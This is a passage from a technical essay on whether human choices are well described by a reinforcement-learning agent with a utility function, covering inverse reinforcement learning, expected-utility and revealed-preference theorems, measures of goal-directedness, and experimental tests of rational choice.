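# Whether human behaviour is well described by a reinforcement-learning agent with a utility function

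## What the question asks and why it matters

A reinforcement-learning agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that learns from experience which actions bring reward, and acts accordingly. Economists, psychologists and neuroscientists use such models to describe people, and computer scientists use them to build machines. Many versions include a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, or to each whole course of events, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. Researchers still disagree about how well any of these models fits people. The question is whether some way of learning, planning and choosing, combined with the right preferences, reproduces what people do.

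The question matters mainly because a positive answer would let researchers use the model to infer what people want from what they do. If researchers knew how people learn, plan and choose, only the utility function would be unknown, and with enough data on behaviour they could try to estimate it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields that already work this way. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice infer preferences from decisions that people make over time, chiefly to forecast how people would respond to a new policy. Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a reward function from observed behaviour, because programmers often cannot write down a formula for the goal they want a machine to pursue, such as scrambling an egg well. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust estimated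 travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the recommendations built on it improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, have a more ambitious use in mind. A machine would work out human values from human behaviour, so nobody would need to write those values down. Some of them object that humans have no utility function to work out, because behavioural economics has found so much irrational choice. But Vanessa Kosoy (2023) holds in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that treating people as agents with values is a useful approximation.

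### The model and its terms

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, a model of acting over time. It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ that gives each single step a number, and a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1 that marks down each further step into the future. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action alone, not on how the agent got there. Discounted and summed, the rewards yield a utility function over whole courses of events:

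$$U(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

When the future is uncertain, the agent ranks its options by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function is the total future reward that an agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy:

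$$V_\pi(s)=\text{average of }U(s,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)\text{ when }\pi\text{ picks every action}$$

An option with a lower immediate reward can have a higher value. Suppose a student gets a reward of −2 for a year of study and 1 every year after that, or 0.5 every year indefinitely for idling. With a discount factor of 0.9, studying has a value of −2 + 9 = 7 and idling has a value of 5, so the student studies. With a discount factor of 0.5, the values are −1 and 1, so the student idles.

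The best value attainable from a state satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent that always took the action with the highest $Q$ would, ties aside, do the same thing every time it came to the same state. People do not, and so most applied work uses softmax choice, also called Boltzmann-rational choice:

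$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{\lambda Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\lambda Q(s,b)}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the inverse temperature. When it is zero the agent picks at random, and when it is large the agent almost always picks the best action. Rawat and Rust explain that economists and computer scientists derive this formula differently. In the economists' version, the person sees things that the analyst cannot, so a deliberate choice looks random to the analyst. In the machine-learning version, the agent earns a bonus for varying its behaviour, which keeps it exploring. Both versions replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smoothed one. They can give the same choice probabilities, although the randomness comes from hidden preferences in the first and from the way the agent acts in the second.

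### The parts of an agent architecture

The agent architecture is everything in the model except the utility function. It consists of a representation of states, a learning rule, a method of planning and a choice rule.

The state representation settles which situations the agent tells apart. If a shopper never looks at the price per kilo, two shelves that differ only in that price are one state for her, however different they are for the analyst. The learning rule settles how experience changes her estimates. A standard example is Q-learning, in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$, lands in state $s'$ and revises its estimate:

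$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\beta\max_{b}Q(s',b)-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent got and what it expected, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Two diners with identical tastes can behave differently because their learning rates differ. Suppose both expect a value of 8 from their usual restaurant and know another that is worth 7, then have a meal worth 2 at the usual one. Ignoring later rewards, the diner with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 7.4 and comes back, while the diner with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers it to 5 and goes elsewhere.

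Planning means working out what actions lead to. Exact planning soon becomes impractical: dividing each of six continuous quantities into ten steps gives a million states to evaluate, and each further quantity multiplies that number by ten. No one believes that people do this in full, so a realistic architecture has to include shortcuts, and which ones people take is an empirical question. Finally, the choice rule turns values into actions. Two examples are softmax and the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent usually takes the best action but, with a small probability ε, takes one of the others at random.

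It often helps to treat the whole architecture as a single function, the planner $P$, which maps a reward function to a policy and includes every bias and limit of the agent:

$$\pi=P(r)$$

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an observed policy $\pi$ and an assumed planner $P$, and looks for a reward function $r$ that fits. It can fail because several reward functions fit equally well even with unlimited data (a failure of identifiability), or because the assumed planner differs from the one that produced the behaviour (misspecification). The discount factor is part of what the agent wants, since it helps turn rewards into a utility function, but an analyst who solves only for the reward function usually has to assume it, as if it were part of the architecture.

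### One step of the inversion

The smallest possible case shows how much hangs on the planner. A person chooses repeatedly between A and B and takes A 73% of the time. Under softmax choice the logarithm of the odds equals the inverse temperature times the difference in utility, so

$$u_A-u_B=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{0.73}{0.27}\approx\frac{0.99}{\lambda}$$

Suppose a person chooses A over B 73% of the time. Under the softmax rule, the estimated difference in value between A and B is about 1 if the inverse temperature is 1, and about 0.5 if it is 2. Doubling the inverse temperature therefore halves the estimate of how much the person prefers A, even though the behaviour is the same. Under the ε-greedy rule, the same 73% implies that the person values A more than B and errs 27% of the time, but it doesn't determine how large the difference in value is.

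More choices help, but only up to a point. Suppose the same person chooses B over a third option C 88% of the time. The logarithm of those odds is about 2, so under softmax the step from C to B is worth twice the step from B to A, whatever the inverse temperature, provided that it stays the same across the choices. The analyst can now also predict that the person will choose A over C about 95% of the time. If she does so only 80% of the time, this softmax model is wrong for her. Three linked percentages can therefore contradict the model, whereas a single percentage cannot, because the model can fit any value between 0 and 100. The three percentages still leave the overall scale of the utilities undetermined, which matters when weighing this person's gains against another's losses.

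### Four meanings of "well described"

Researchers who call a model a good description of behaviour may mean that it predicts choices, summarises them compactly, matches the mechanism in the brain that produces them, or still works in new situations. A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

Prediction is the easiest to check, and it does not require a utility function. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) used a lookup table to predict how people value lotteries. For each lottery, the table gave the average answer for that lottery in other data. With enough answers per lottery, no theory based on the lottery's prizes and odds can do better on average. However, the table contains no preferences and cannot predict how people will value a new lottery.

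Compression rewards a model for describing much behaviour briefly. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, treats each model as a code for writing down the data and prefers the model with the shortest total description:

$$\text{description length}=-\log(\text{best likelihood of the data})+\text{complexity}$$

The complexity term is larger for a model that could have fitted many different data sets. To test this, Cueva simulated answers to 50 lotteries from two models with two free parameters each. One was expected utility with a curved utility function. The other had a straight utility function and warped probabilities, so its agents might treat a 10% chance as though it were larger. When expected utility had generated the data, cross-validation, the usual test of prediction on held-out data, picked the right model in only 68% of the simulations. Two standard criteria that count parameters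 picked it in 48%, which is about chance, and description length picked it in 99%. The warped-probability model had the same number of parameters but was far more flexible, and it often fitted the noise. Because the agents were simulated, the result doesn't show which model is true of people, but it does show that expected utility can lose a comparison of predictive accuracy even when it is correct.

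Requiring a model to match the mechanism behind behaviour is a stronger demand than requiring it to match the behaviour alone. Successive approximation and policy iteration, two standard methods of solving a Markov decision process, reach the same best policy by different computations, so an observer who sees only the finished policy cannot tell which one the agent used. Identifying the method requires other evidence, such as the course of learning, response times or brain recordings.

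Economists estimate preferences mostly to predict behaviour in new situations. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that a summary of past behaviour could not show what a lower tax would do. In work that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then recomputed the market under other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. This forecast is only as reliable as the assumption that tastes stay the same when the tax changes. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) calls models that transfer to new situations "portable", and starts from the expectation that economic models are more portable, though less accurate, than flexible machine-learning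 algorithms.

Recovering values requires transfer, because we want to learn what people would want in circumstances nobody has yet observed. It also requires getting part of the mechanism right. Suppose one analyst describes a person by softmax choice with inverse temperature 1 and some set of utilities, and a second analyst reverses the sign of both, so that the person tends to pick what she likes less. The two descriptions agree on every one-step choice, even in unfamiliar situations, but give opposite accounts of what is good for her. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued from cases like this that behaviour alone cannot reveal values, a conclusion that Kosoy disputes. At the least, a description must put the boundary between utility function and architecture in the right place. How neurons carry out the computation matters much less, except as evidence about that boundary.

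### Completeness and restrictiveness

Two measures from economics make some of this countable. Raw accuracy is a poor guide, because some behaviour is more predictable than other behaviour. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues point out that 55% accuracy would be a triumph for a forecast of whether a share will rise and a disgrace for a forecast of the Earth's movement. They therefore define completeness as the share of the predictable variation that a model captures:

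$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{error of naive rule}-\text{error of model}}{\text{error of naive rule}-\text{lowest achievable error}}$$

Suppose people state their certainty equivalent for a lottery ticket, which is the smallest sure sum they would accept in place of it. In this invented example, a naive rule that always predicts the ticket's average payout has an error of 100, and a model has an error of 70. The best possible rule based on the prizes and odds has an error of 60, because different people give different answers about the same ticket. The model removes 30% of the naive rule's error, but its completeness is (100 − 70)/(100 − 60), or 75%, because even the best rule would remove only 40%.

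This example is based on 8,906 certainty equivalents from 179 students in Zurich, who valued 50 lotteries. The naive rule had an error of 103.81, and the lookup table, which stood in for the best achievable rule, had an error of 65.58. Expected utility had an error of 99.67, which gives it a completeness of 11%. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people treat gains and losses separately and weigh probabilities unevenly, had an error of 67.38 and a completeness of 95%.

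The 11% measures how much a bend in the utility curve adds to the naive rule, which is very little on these lotteries. It does not show that utility functions miss nine tenths of what people do, because the naive rule is itself an expected-utility agent whose utility is linear in money, and the fitted utility curve was almost straight too. The 95% applies to the average answer to each lottery. Much of the remaining error comes from differences between students, which an analyst would need in order to recover one person's values. Completeness also depends on the experiment. A model of how people play unfamiliar games, in which players reason to different depths about their opponents, was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% on another.

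A model may also score highly because it would have fitted anything. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) measure this by fitting the model to randomly generated patterns of behaviour that respect a few basic rules, such as that nobody values a plainly better lottery less. For each pattern, they divide the model's error by the error of the naive rule. The average of these ratios is the model's restrictiveness. A value near 0 means that the model can imitate almost any pattern, and a value near 1 means that it fits most of them hardly better than the naive rule does.

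On the Zurich lotteries that involved only gains, prospect theory with three free parameters had a completeness of 0.95 and a restrictiveness of 0.29. It also captured on average 71% of the variation in computer-generated data, so part of its success with real people comes from its flexibility. Expected utility had a completeness of 0.18 and a restrictiveness of 0.81. It rules out many patterns of behaviour, including most of what the students did beyond following the average payout. A version of prospect theory with a linear utility function and distorted probabilities reached 0.91 and 0.49, nearly matching the fit of the full theory with much less flexibility. Fudenberg and colleagues leave it to the analyst to weigh completeness against restrictiveness. Cueva regards this as a gap, since the model that fits better is often less restrictive, and his compression measure fills it by combining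 fit and flexibility into a single length. On the Zurich data, this measure favours simple probability-weighting models over richer forms of prospect theory.

Both measures score whichever model in a family best fits the data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, objects that a theory as people actually hold it includes a view about which parameter values are plausible. When Einsiedler took the parameters from earlier literature instead of fitting them to the Zurich data, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness and expected utility kept 85%, though expected utility's fitted completeness was much lower to begin with. The objection matters especially for inferring people's values from their choices. An analyst who solves for a utility function has to settle the architecture on other grounds first, because an architecture that is free to adjust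 to the same choices can account for behaviour that the utility function was supposed to explain.

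## When a utility function says anything about behaviour

### A utility function for every policy

For any behaviour whatever, some utility function makes that behaviour optimal. Consider a person who is always either hungry or full, and who can either eat or wait. Suppose she waits whenever she is hungry and eats whenever she is full. An analyst can account for this odd policy by giving her a reward of 1 for each action that the policy picks and 0 for the alternative:

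| State | Reward for eating | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 0 | 1 |
| Full | 1 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, following the policy earns her 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If she departs from it once, she gets 0 now and at most 0.9 × 10 = 9 later. Her policy is therefore optimal, however eating and waiting affect her hunger. Swapping the ones and zeros makes the opposite policy optimal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses the same construction with rewards of +1 and −1. Kosoy adds in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the policy stays optimal whatever the agent believes about the world.

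Random behaviour is no harder to fit. Suppose the person eats 30% of the time when hungry, and the analyst assumes softmax choice with an inverse temperature of 1. The analyst can then set each reward to the logarithm of the probability of the action:

$$r(s,a)=\ln \pi(a|s)$$

In each state the exponentials of these rewards sum to 1, so the smoothed value of every state is ln 1 = 0. $Q(s,a)$ therefore equals the immediate reward, and the softmax rule returns exactly the observed probabilities.

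Yet in the previous section's example, three linked percentages contradicted softmax choice because option A had to have the same utility whether the alternative was B or C. The trivial reward drops that requirement by assigning unrelated numbers to taking A when B is on offer and taking A when C is on offer.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected to a common argument about advanced AI on the grounds that maximising a utility function does not imply having goals. He reasoned that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his reasoning with a creature that only twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but replies that it misses a connection between consistent preferences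 and goals.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to make a utility function informative about behaviour. An analyst can restrict what the function may depend on, for instance by excluding the person's own actions, or penalise complicated functions.

### Preferences among gambles

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assigned utilities to outcomes and showed that a person's preferences among gambles amount to maximising expected utility exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies these axioms to reinforcement learning. Below, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are gambles, $A\succsim B$ means the person likes $A$ at least as much as $B$, and $pA+(1-p)C$ is a gamble that yields $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise.

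Completeness requires that for any two gambles, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them, which rules out having no view. Someone torn between a career in music and one in law isn't indifferent if a slightly higher salary in law leaves her just as torn, because an indifferent person would then choose law.

Transitivity requires that if $A\succsim B$ and $B\succsim C$, then $A\succsim C$. This rules out cycles, such as preferring music to law, law to medicine and medicine to music.

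Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third one leaves their order unchanged:

$$A\succsim B\quad\text{if and only if}\quad pA+(1-p)C\succsim pB+(1-p)C,\qquad 0<p<1$$

This rules out some goals that sound sensible. Suppose a courier wants the highest average profit with no more than one fine a week on average. Route A brings a profit of 500 and one fine a week, and route B brings 800 and two fines, so she prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides each week whether she drives her route or stays at home, with no profit and no fines. Route A then averages 250 and half a fine, and route B averages 400 and one fine. Both are within her limit, so she now prefers B. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this form, which maximise one average subject to a limit on another, can violate both independence and continuity.

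Continuity requires that if $A\succsim B\succsim C$, there is some probability $p$ at which the person is indifferent between $B$ and $pA+(1-p)C$. This rules out outcomes so bad that the person would never accept even a tiny chance of them. Someone who crosses a road to collect ten euros accepts a tiny chance of death for a small gain, which fits the axiom.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function $u$ of outcomes exists such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. An analyst can build this function by asking her to compare gambles. Suppose she likes an apple best, a banana second and chocolate least. The analyst sets the utility of the apple to 1 and that of the chocolate to 0. If she is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 60% chance of the apple and a 40% chance of chocolate,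 the banana has a utility of 0.6. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The analyst can now predict her choice between any two gambles over these snacks, and her actual choices can show that the predictions are wrong.

The predictions depend on which outcomes count as the same. In a well-known kind of example, a parent has one concert ticket and two children, Ann and Ben. The parent doesn't mind who gets it, but prefers tossing a coin to choosing. This violates independence, which implies that if giving the ticket to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben, a half chance of each is also as good as giving it to Ben. The violation disappears if "Ben gets the ticket after a fair toss" and "Ben gets the ticket because I picked him" are different outcomes. This seems the right way to describe a parent who cares about fairness. But if an analyst redescribes the outcomes after every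 violation, a utility function can again fit any behaviour.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to choices where the probabilities are not given. A person who satisfies his axioms acts as if she had both a utility function and a probability for every event. Her bets reveal these probabilities. If she prefers a bet that pays 100 euros when it rains to one that pays 100 euros when it doesn't, she considers rain more likely. This inference assumes that 100 euros are worth the same to her in any weather. Without that assumption, we could halve the probability of rain, double the utility of everything that happens in the rain, and rescale the probabilities to sum to one, and the model would still predict the same choices. An observer therefore couldn't separate her beliefs from her desires using her choices alone.

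### Purchases and Afriat's theorem

Most economic data consist of purchases rather than gambles. In observation $t$, a consumer faces prices $p^t$ and buys a bundle of goods $x^t$. Her choice reveals that she likes $x^t$ at least as much as any bundle that cost no more at those prices, and that she strictly prefers it to any bundle that cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference holds when no chain of these preferences that includes a strict one leads from a bundle back to itself.

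Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a constant utility function fits every set of purchases, because a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles may buy anything. To get a testable claim, the analyst has to assume that the consumer would always like a little more of something. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that, for any finite set of purchases, this assumption is compatible with the data exactly when the generalised axiom holds. The axiom holds exactly when a computer can find a number $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ for each observation such that

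$$u^s\le u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x^s-x^t)\quad\text{for all }s,t$$

These numbers yield a utility function that explains every purchase:

$$U(x)=\min_t\left[u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x-x^t)\right]$$

Suppose a person has an income of 10. At prices (1, 2) she buys 6 units of the first good and 2 of the second, and at prices (2, 1) she buys 2 and 6. Each bundle would have cost 14 at the other prices, so she has revealed no preference between them. Setting both $u^t$ to 0 and both $\lambda^t$ to 1 satisfies the inequalities and gives

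$$U(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1+2x_2-10,\;2x_1+x_2-10)$$

Both of her purchases have a utility of 0, and no bundle she could afford on either occasion has a higher utility. Doubling the second expression in the brackets gives different preferences that fit the same purchases, so passing the test does not single out one utility function. Afriat's construction also always gives a concave utility function, which means that the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the weighted average of their utilities. Data of this kind therefore cannot show that a consumer's true preferences lack this property.

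Now suppose that at prices (1, 2) she buys (2, 4), and at prices (2, 1) she buys (4, 2). Both purchases cost 10, but each bundle would have cost 8 when she bought the other. Her first purchase implies that she strictly prefers (2, 4) to (4, 2), and her second implies the reverse. No utility function that rises with the quantity of each good can explain both purchases.

One such contradiction in a thousand purchases would make the exact test fail, so Afriat proposed a graded version in 1973. The critical cost efficiency index shrinks every budget by the same factor $e$. A purchase then reveals a preference only over bundles that cost no more than $e$ times what the consumer spent:

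$$e\,p^t\cdot x^t\;\ge\;p^t\cdot y$$

The index is the largest $e$ (up to 1) at which the contradictions vanish, or the limit of such values. In the example it is 0.8. At that value each bundle costs as much as the shrunken budget, so both preferences become weak and she may be indifferent. *Rationalizability, cost-rationalizability, and Afriat's efficiency index* interprets the index as a measure of waste, since the consumer spends more than she needs to reach her utility targets. If she is indifferent between the two bundles, she could have had the same utility for 8 each time instead of 10.

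A high index means little if the budgets gave the consumer few chances to contradict herself. Suppose she divides her 10 at random between the two goods on both occasions. She violates the axiom only if her first purchase would have been cheaper at the second prices and her second purchase cheaper at the first prices. Each has a probability of one third, so she passes eight times out of nine. If only her income changed, she would always pass. A serious test needs many budgets that cross one another.

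Economists have similar tests for narrower classes of utility function. Dziewulski and colleagues list tests for expected utility, expected utility with subjective probabilities, and exponentially discounted utility, all of which work on finite data. More possible choices would contradict a narrower class, so we learn more about a consumer who passes its test.

### Rewards that add up over time

A reinforcement-learning agent needs a utility function over outcomes that is also a sum of rewards for single steps. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which this reward hypothesis is true.

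They start from preferences among gambles whose outcomes are histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, every history has a utility. The reward for a step can then be the change in utility that the step brings. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so computing it may require complete memory. A Markov reward, which depends on the current step alone, requires a fifth axiom. In terms of utilities, it states that putting the same step $t$ before two histories $A$ and $B$ multiplies the difference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1:

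$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\left[u(A)-u(B)\right]$$

Bowling and colleagues prove that all five axioms hold if and only if the utility of a history has the form

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $h$ is the rest of the history. The discount factor may vary from step to step, so the standard model with its constant $\beta$ is stricter still.

People violate the fifth axiom whenever the past changes what they want next. Someone may prefer a week at the beach to a week in the mountains, but prefer the mountains after a week at the beach. The difference in utility then changes sign, which multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot do. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that inverse reinforcement learning may give poor results unless the person's preferences satisfy axioms of this kind.

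Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, approach the same limit from particular tasks. Their simplest interesting case has two states and two actions, and the only acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. Suppose a person chooses fish or meat at lunch and again at dinner, and likes variety. Fish then meat is as good as meat then fish, and both are better than the same dish twice. Write $f_L$ and $m_L$ for the rewards of fish and meat at lunch, and $f_D$ and $m_D$ for the discounted rewards at dinner. If both varied menus have value $V$, then

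$$(f_L+f_D)+(m_L+m_D)=(f_L+m_D)+(m_L+f_D)=2V$$

The values of the two repetitive menus therefore also average $V$, so one of them must be at least as good as variety. No reward function over meals and dishes can express this person's taste.

Tasks that no Markov reward can express are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no Markov reward could express, and the share of expressible sets fell as the policies in a set differed more from one another.

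Enlarging the state solves the problem. If "dinner after fish" and "dinner after meat" are separate states, a reward function can give a higher reward to the dish she didn't have at lunch. But every addition to the state gives the analyst more rewards to adjust. If the state contained the entire past, no situation would recur, and the analyst could again reward each action just because the person took it. An analyst who wants a testable model has to decide in advance how much of the past the state can include.

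Observing only one habit also hides the problem. If the person always has fish at lunch and meat at dinner, the trivial reward explains it perfectly. Her taste for variety shows only if she sometimes reverses the order, or if somebody asks her about menus she does not choose. Changing the environment can also reveal the problem. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. A person could therefore look like a reward maximiser both at home and at work, even though no single reward function explains her behaviour in both places.

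### Goals against habits

A complexity penalty allows a wide class of utility functions but favours the simpler ones. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses such a penalty to compare describing a system as a device, which maps observations directly to actions, with describing it as an agent, which acts to achieve a goal. Its examples come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. "It wants to reach the ground" describes a falling stone poorly because it doesn't explain the curved path. A thermostat is a borderline case because a rule about when to heat is as short as a goal about the temperature. The neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo could play well without looking ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

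Suppose a system receives observations $x$ and takes actions $y$. The likelihood of its actions is a weighted average over many possible devices $d$, or over many possible utility functions $u$:

$$M_{\text{device}}=\sum_d w_d\,P(y|x,d),\qquad M_{\text{agent}}=\sum_u w_u\,P(y|x,u)$$

Orseau and colleagues give the two descriptions prior probabilities of one half each. By Bayes' rule, which turns likelihoods into probabilities of hypotheses,

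$$P(\text{agent}|x,y)=\frac{M_{\text{agent}}}{M_{\text{agent}}+M_{\text{device}}}$$

In the general version, a device or utility function that takes $\ell$ bits to describe has weight $2^{-\ell}$. A trivial utility function has to list the action for every situation, so its description is about as long as that of a device that behaves the same way, and calling the system an agent brings no advantage.

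They tested a simpler version in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent sought one of the balloons and followed the ε-greedy rule. They treated each balloon as equally likely to be the goal, and every value of ε as equally likely. A device chose its move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 possible contexts.

Their formulas show how the penalty works. Suppose a system moves right ten times, meets a wall, turns upward and moves up nine more times, and every move is the single best one for reaching the red balloon. The agent description needs only the goal and has a likelihood of about 1/84, while the device description needs a separate rule for each of three contexts and has a likelihood of 1/251,680, so the odds are about 3,000 to 1 in favour of an agent. If the system had moved 20 steps in a straight line, the device description would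 have needed only one rule, and the odds would have been 21 to 1.

The results on the paper's own trajectories mostly match intuition. Running in circles for 25 steps favoured a device by more than 200 million to 1, and following the walls also strongly favoured a device. A direct route to the magenta balloon favoured an agent by roughly 940 to 1. A route to the blue balloon that took 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough, favoured an agent by almost 100,000 to 1, because a long and difficult path is hard to explain without a goal. A hundred random moves fitted both descriptions badly but favoured a device by about 12 to 1.

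The trajectory most instructive for describing people is one that headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. Describing it as the behaviour of an agent with one fixed goal worked much worse than describing it as the behaviour of a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent description became far better than the device description. The behaviour hadn't changed, so the result depended on which agent architectures they allowed.

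The verdict also depends on how they measure complexity. If the measure ignores computing time, a device can contain a program that plans like an agent, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of that program. Penalising computing time prevents this, but then almost anything may look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't apply to the planning built into the agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on utility functions, such as $2^{-2\ell}$. They describe the resulting probability as subjective, which seems right, since reasonable observers could choose different penalties.

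MacDermott and colleagues restrict the variables instead. They measure how much better a system's actions can be predicted by assuming it maximises a utility function over chosen variables, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming it acts at random. When cheese is placed to a mouse's left or right, a mouse that goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores the maximum of 0.69. If the variables included the mouse's own movements, any fixed way of moving could reach the maximum, so the analyst has to leave them out. The analyst also has to think of the right variables, because a system that pursues something nobody measured will get a misleadingly low score.

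A high score does not guarantee that the utility function matches the agent's true goal either. One experiment used optimal policies for a grid in which a row of squares could count as the goal. As the row grew longer, their score for the true reward function fell, because more policies did well on that function. A utility function that rewarded only the nearest goal squares gave a higher score. The observed agent had no reason to visit the other goal squares, so its behaviour made its goal look narrower than it was.

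The measure also requires the analyst to run other policies in the same environment, which is easy in a grid world and usually impossible in a human life. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a different approach that favours simple reward functions and also counts nearly optimal policies, since no real agent is optimal at anything difficult.

### What the theorems leave open about people

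Each of these results connects a pattern of choices with a kind of utility function. Whether people's choices follow the pattern has to be tested, so the results alone don't show that people have utility functions. People also make slips, so researchers have to accept some violations, and no theorem determines how low an efficiency index can fall before they should reject the model.

When choices violate an axiom, the analyst can either change what the utility function depends on, or keep the function and attribute the violation to the agent's architecture. Bowling and colleagues favour separating the goal from the architecture. They argue that the irrational choices psychologists have found do not refute the reward hypothesis, because having a rational goal is different from pursuing it well. This is a fair defence of a claim about goals, but it does not show that a reinforcement-learning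 agent describes people, because we cannot predict behaviour from a goal without also specifying the architecture that pursues it.

Kosoy treats the theorems of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage as evidence for expected utility because they derive such a specific result from a few natural assumptions, but she doesn't treat them as proof. She puts more weight on the success of the fields built on expected utility, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. That success is a good reason to use expected utility in designing agents, but it is weaker evidence about people, because a theory can work well for designing machines and still describe human choices badly.

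Even perfectly consistent choices would not show how a person decides. Suppose someone spends half of her money on each of two goods out of habit. At any prices and income, she buys exactly what a person maximising the product of the two quantities would buy, so she always passes Afriat's test. The two descriptions predict different choices only in a new situation, for instance if the shop limits how much of one good each customer can buy. The maximiser would spend the leftover money on the other good, while the person with the habit might keep it.

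## Experiments on choices between known options

Experimenters can test the utility function almost on its own by telling participants each option's prizes and probabilities, or its date of payment. Participants then have nothing to learn and hardly anything to plan, so a slow learning rate or poor foresight cannot explain choices that contradict each other. The weakest claim researchers test this way is that some utility function, of any shape, fits a person's choices. Expected utility is a stronger claim, and exponential discounting also restricts choices over time.

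### Choices along budget lines

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested the weakest claim in an online experiment with 1,182 adults from the general Dutch population. Each participant made 25 decisions about how to divide points between a blue account and a red one. For each decision, the computer picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it drew one of the 25 decisions at random and paid the participant 25 cents for each point that counted in that decision.

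On one possible budget line, a participant could have 100 blue points, 50 red points or a mixture, giving up two blue points for each red one. A very cautious person would take about 33 of each, and a person who cared only about the average payout would take 100 blue. The lines changed at random each round and often crossed, so people had many chances to make inconsistent choices.

The critical cost efficiency index is the largest share of every budget at which the contradictions disappear. Participants averaged 0.881. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 participants who picked points on the lines at random, and who averaged 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5% of the random choosers. About 23% of the real participants never contradicted themselves, and 45% scored above 0.95, the threshold that the economist Hal Varian suggested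 for counting someone as a utility maximiser. One in ten scored below 0.68, which is barely above the random choosers' average.

Scores varied more within groups than between them. People under 35 averaged 0.920 and people over 64 averaged 0.843. With other characteristics held constant, Choi and colleagues estimated that older participants lost about 5 percentage points more of their earnings to inconsistent choices than young ones did, and that people on low incomes lost about 3 points more than people on high ones. Among 517 households with similar incomes, education and family structure, households had about 18% more wealth for each standard deviation increase in the score of the person who managed the money, although the estimate is imprecise. An analyst who inferred preferences from choices and assumed the same inverse temperature for everyone would mistake some participants' noisier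 choices for weaker preferences.

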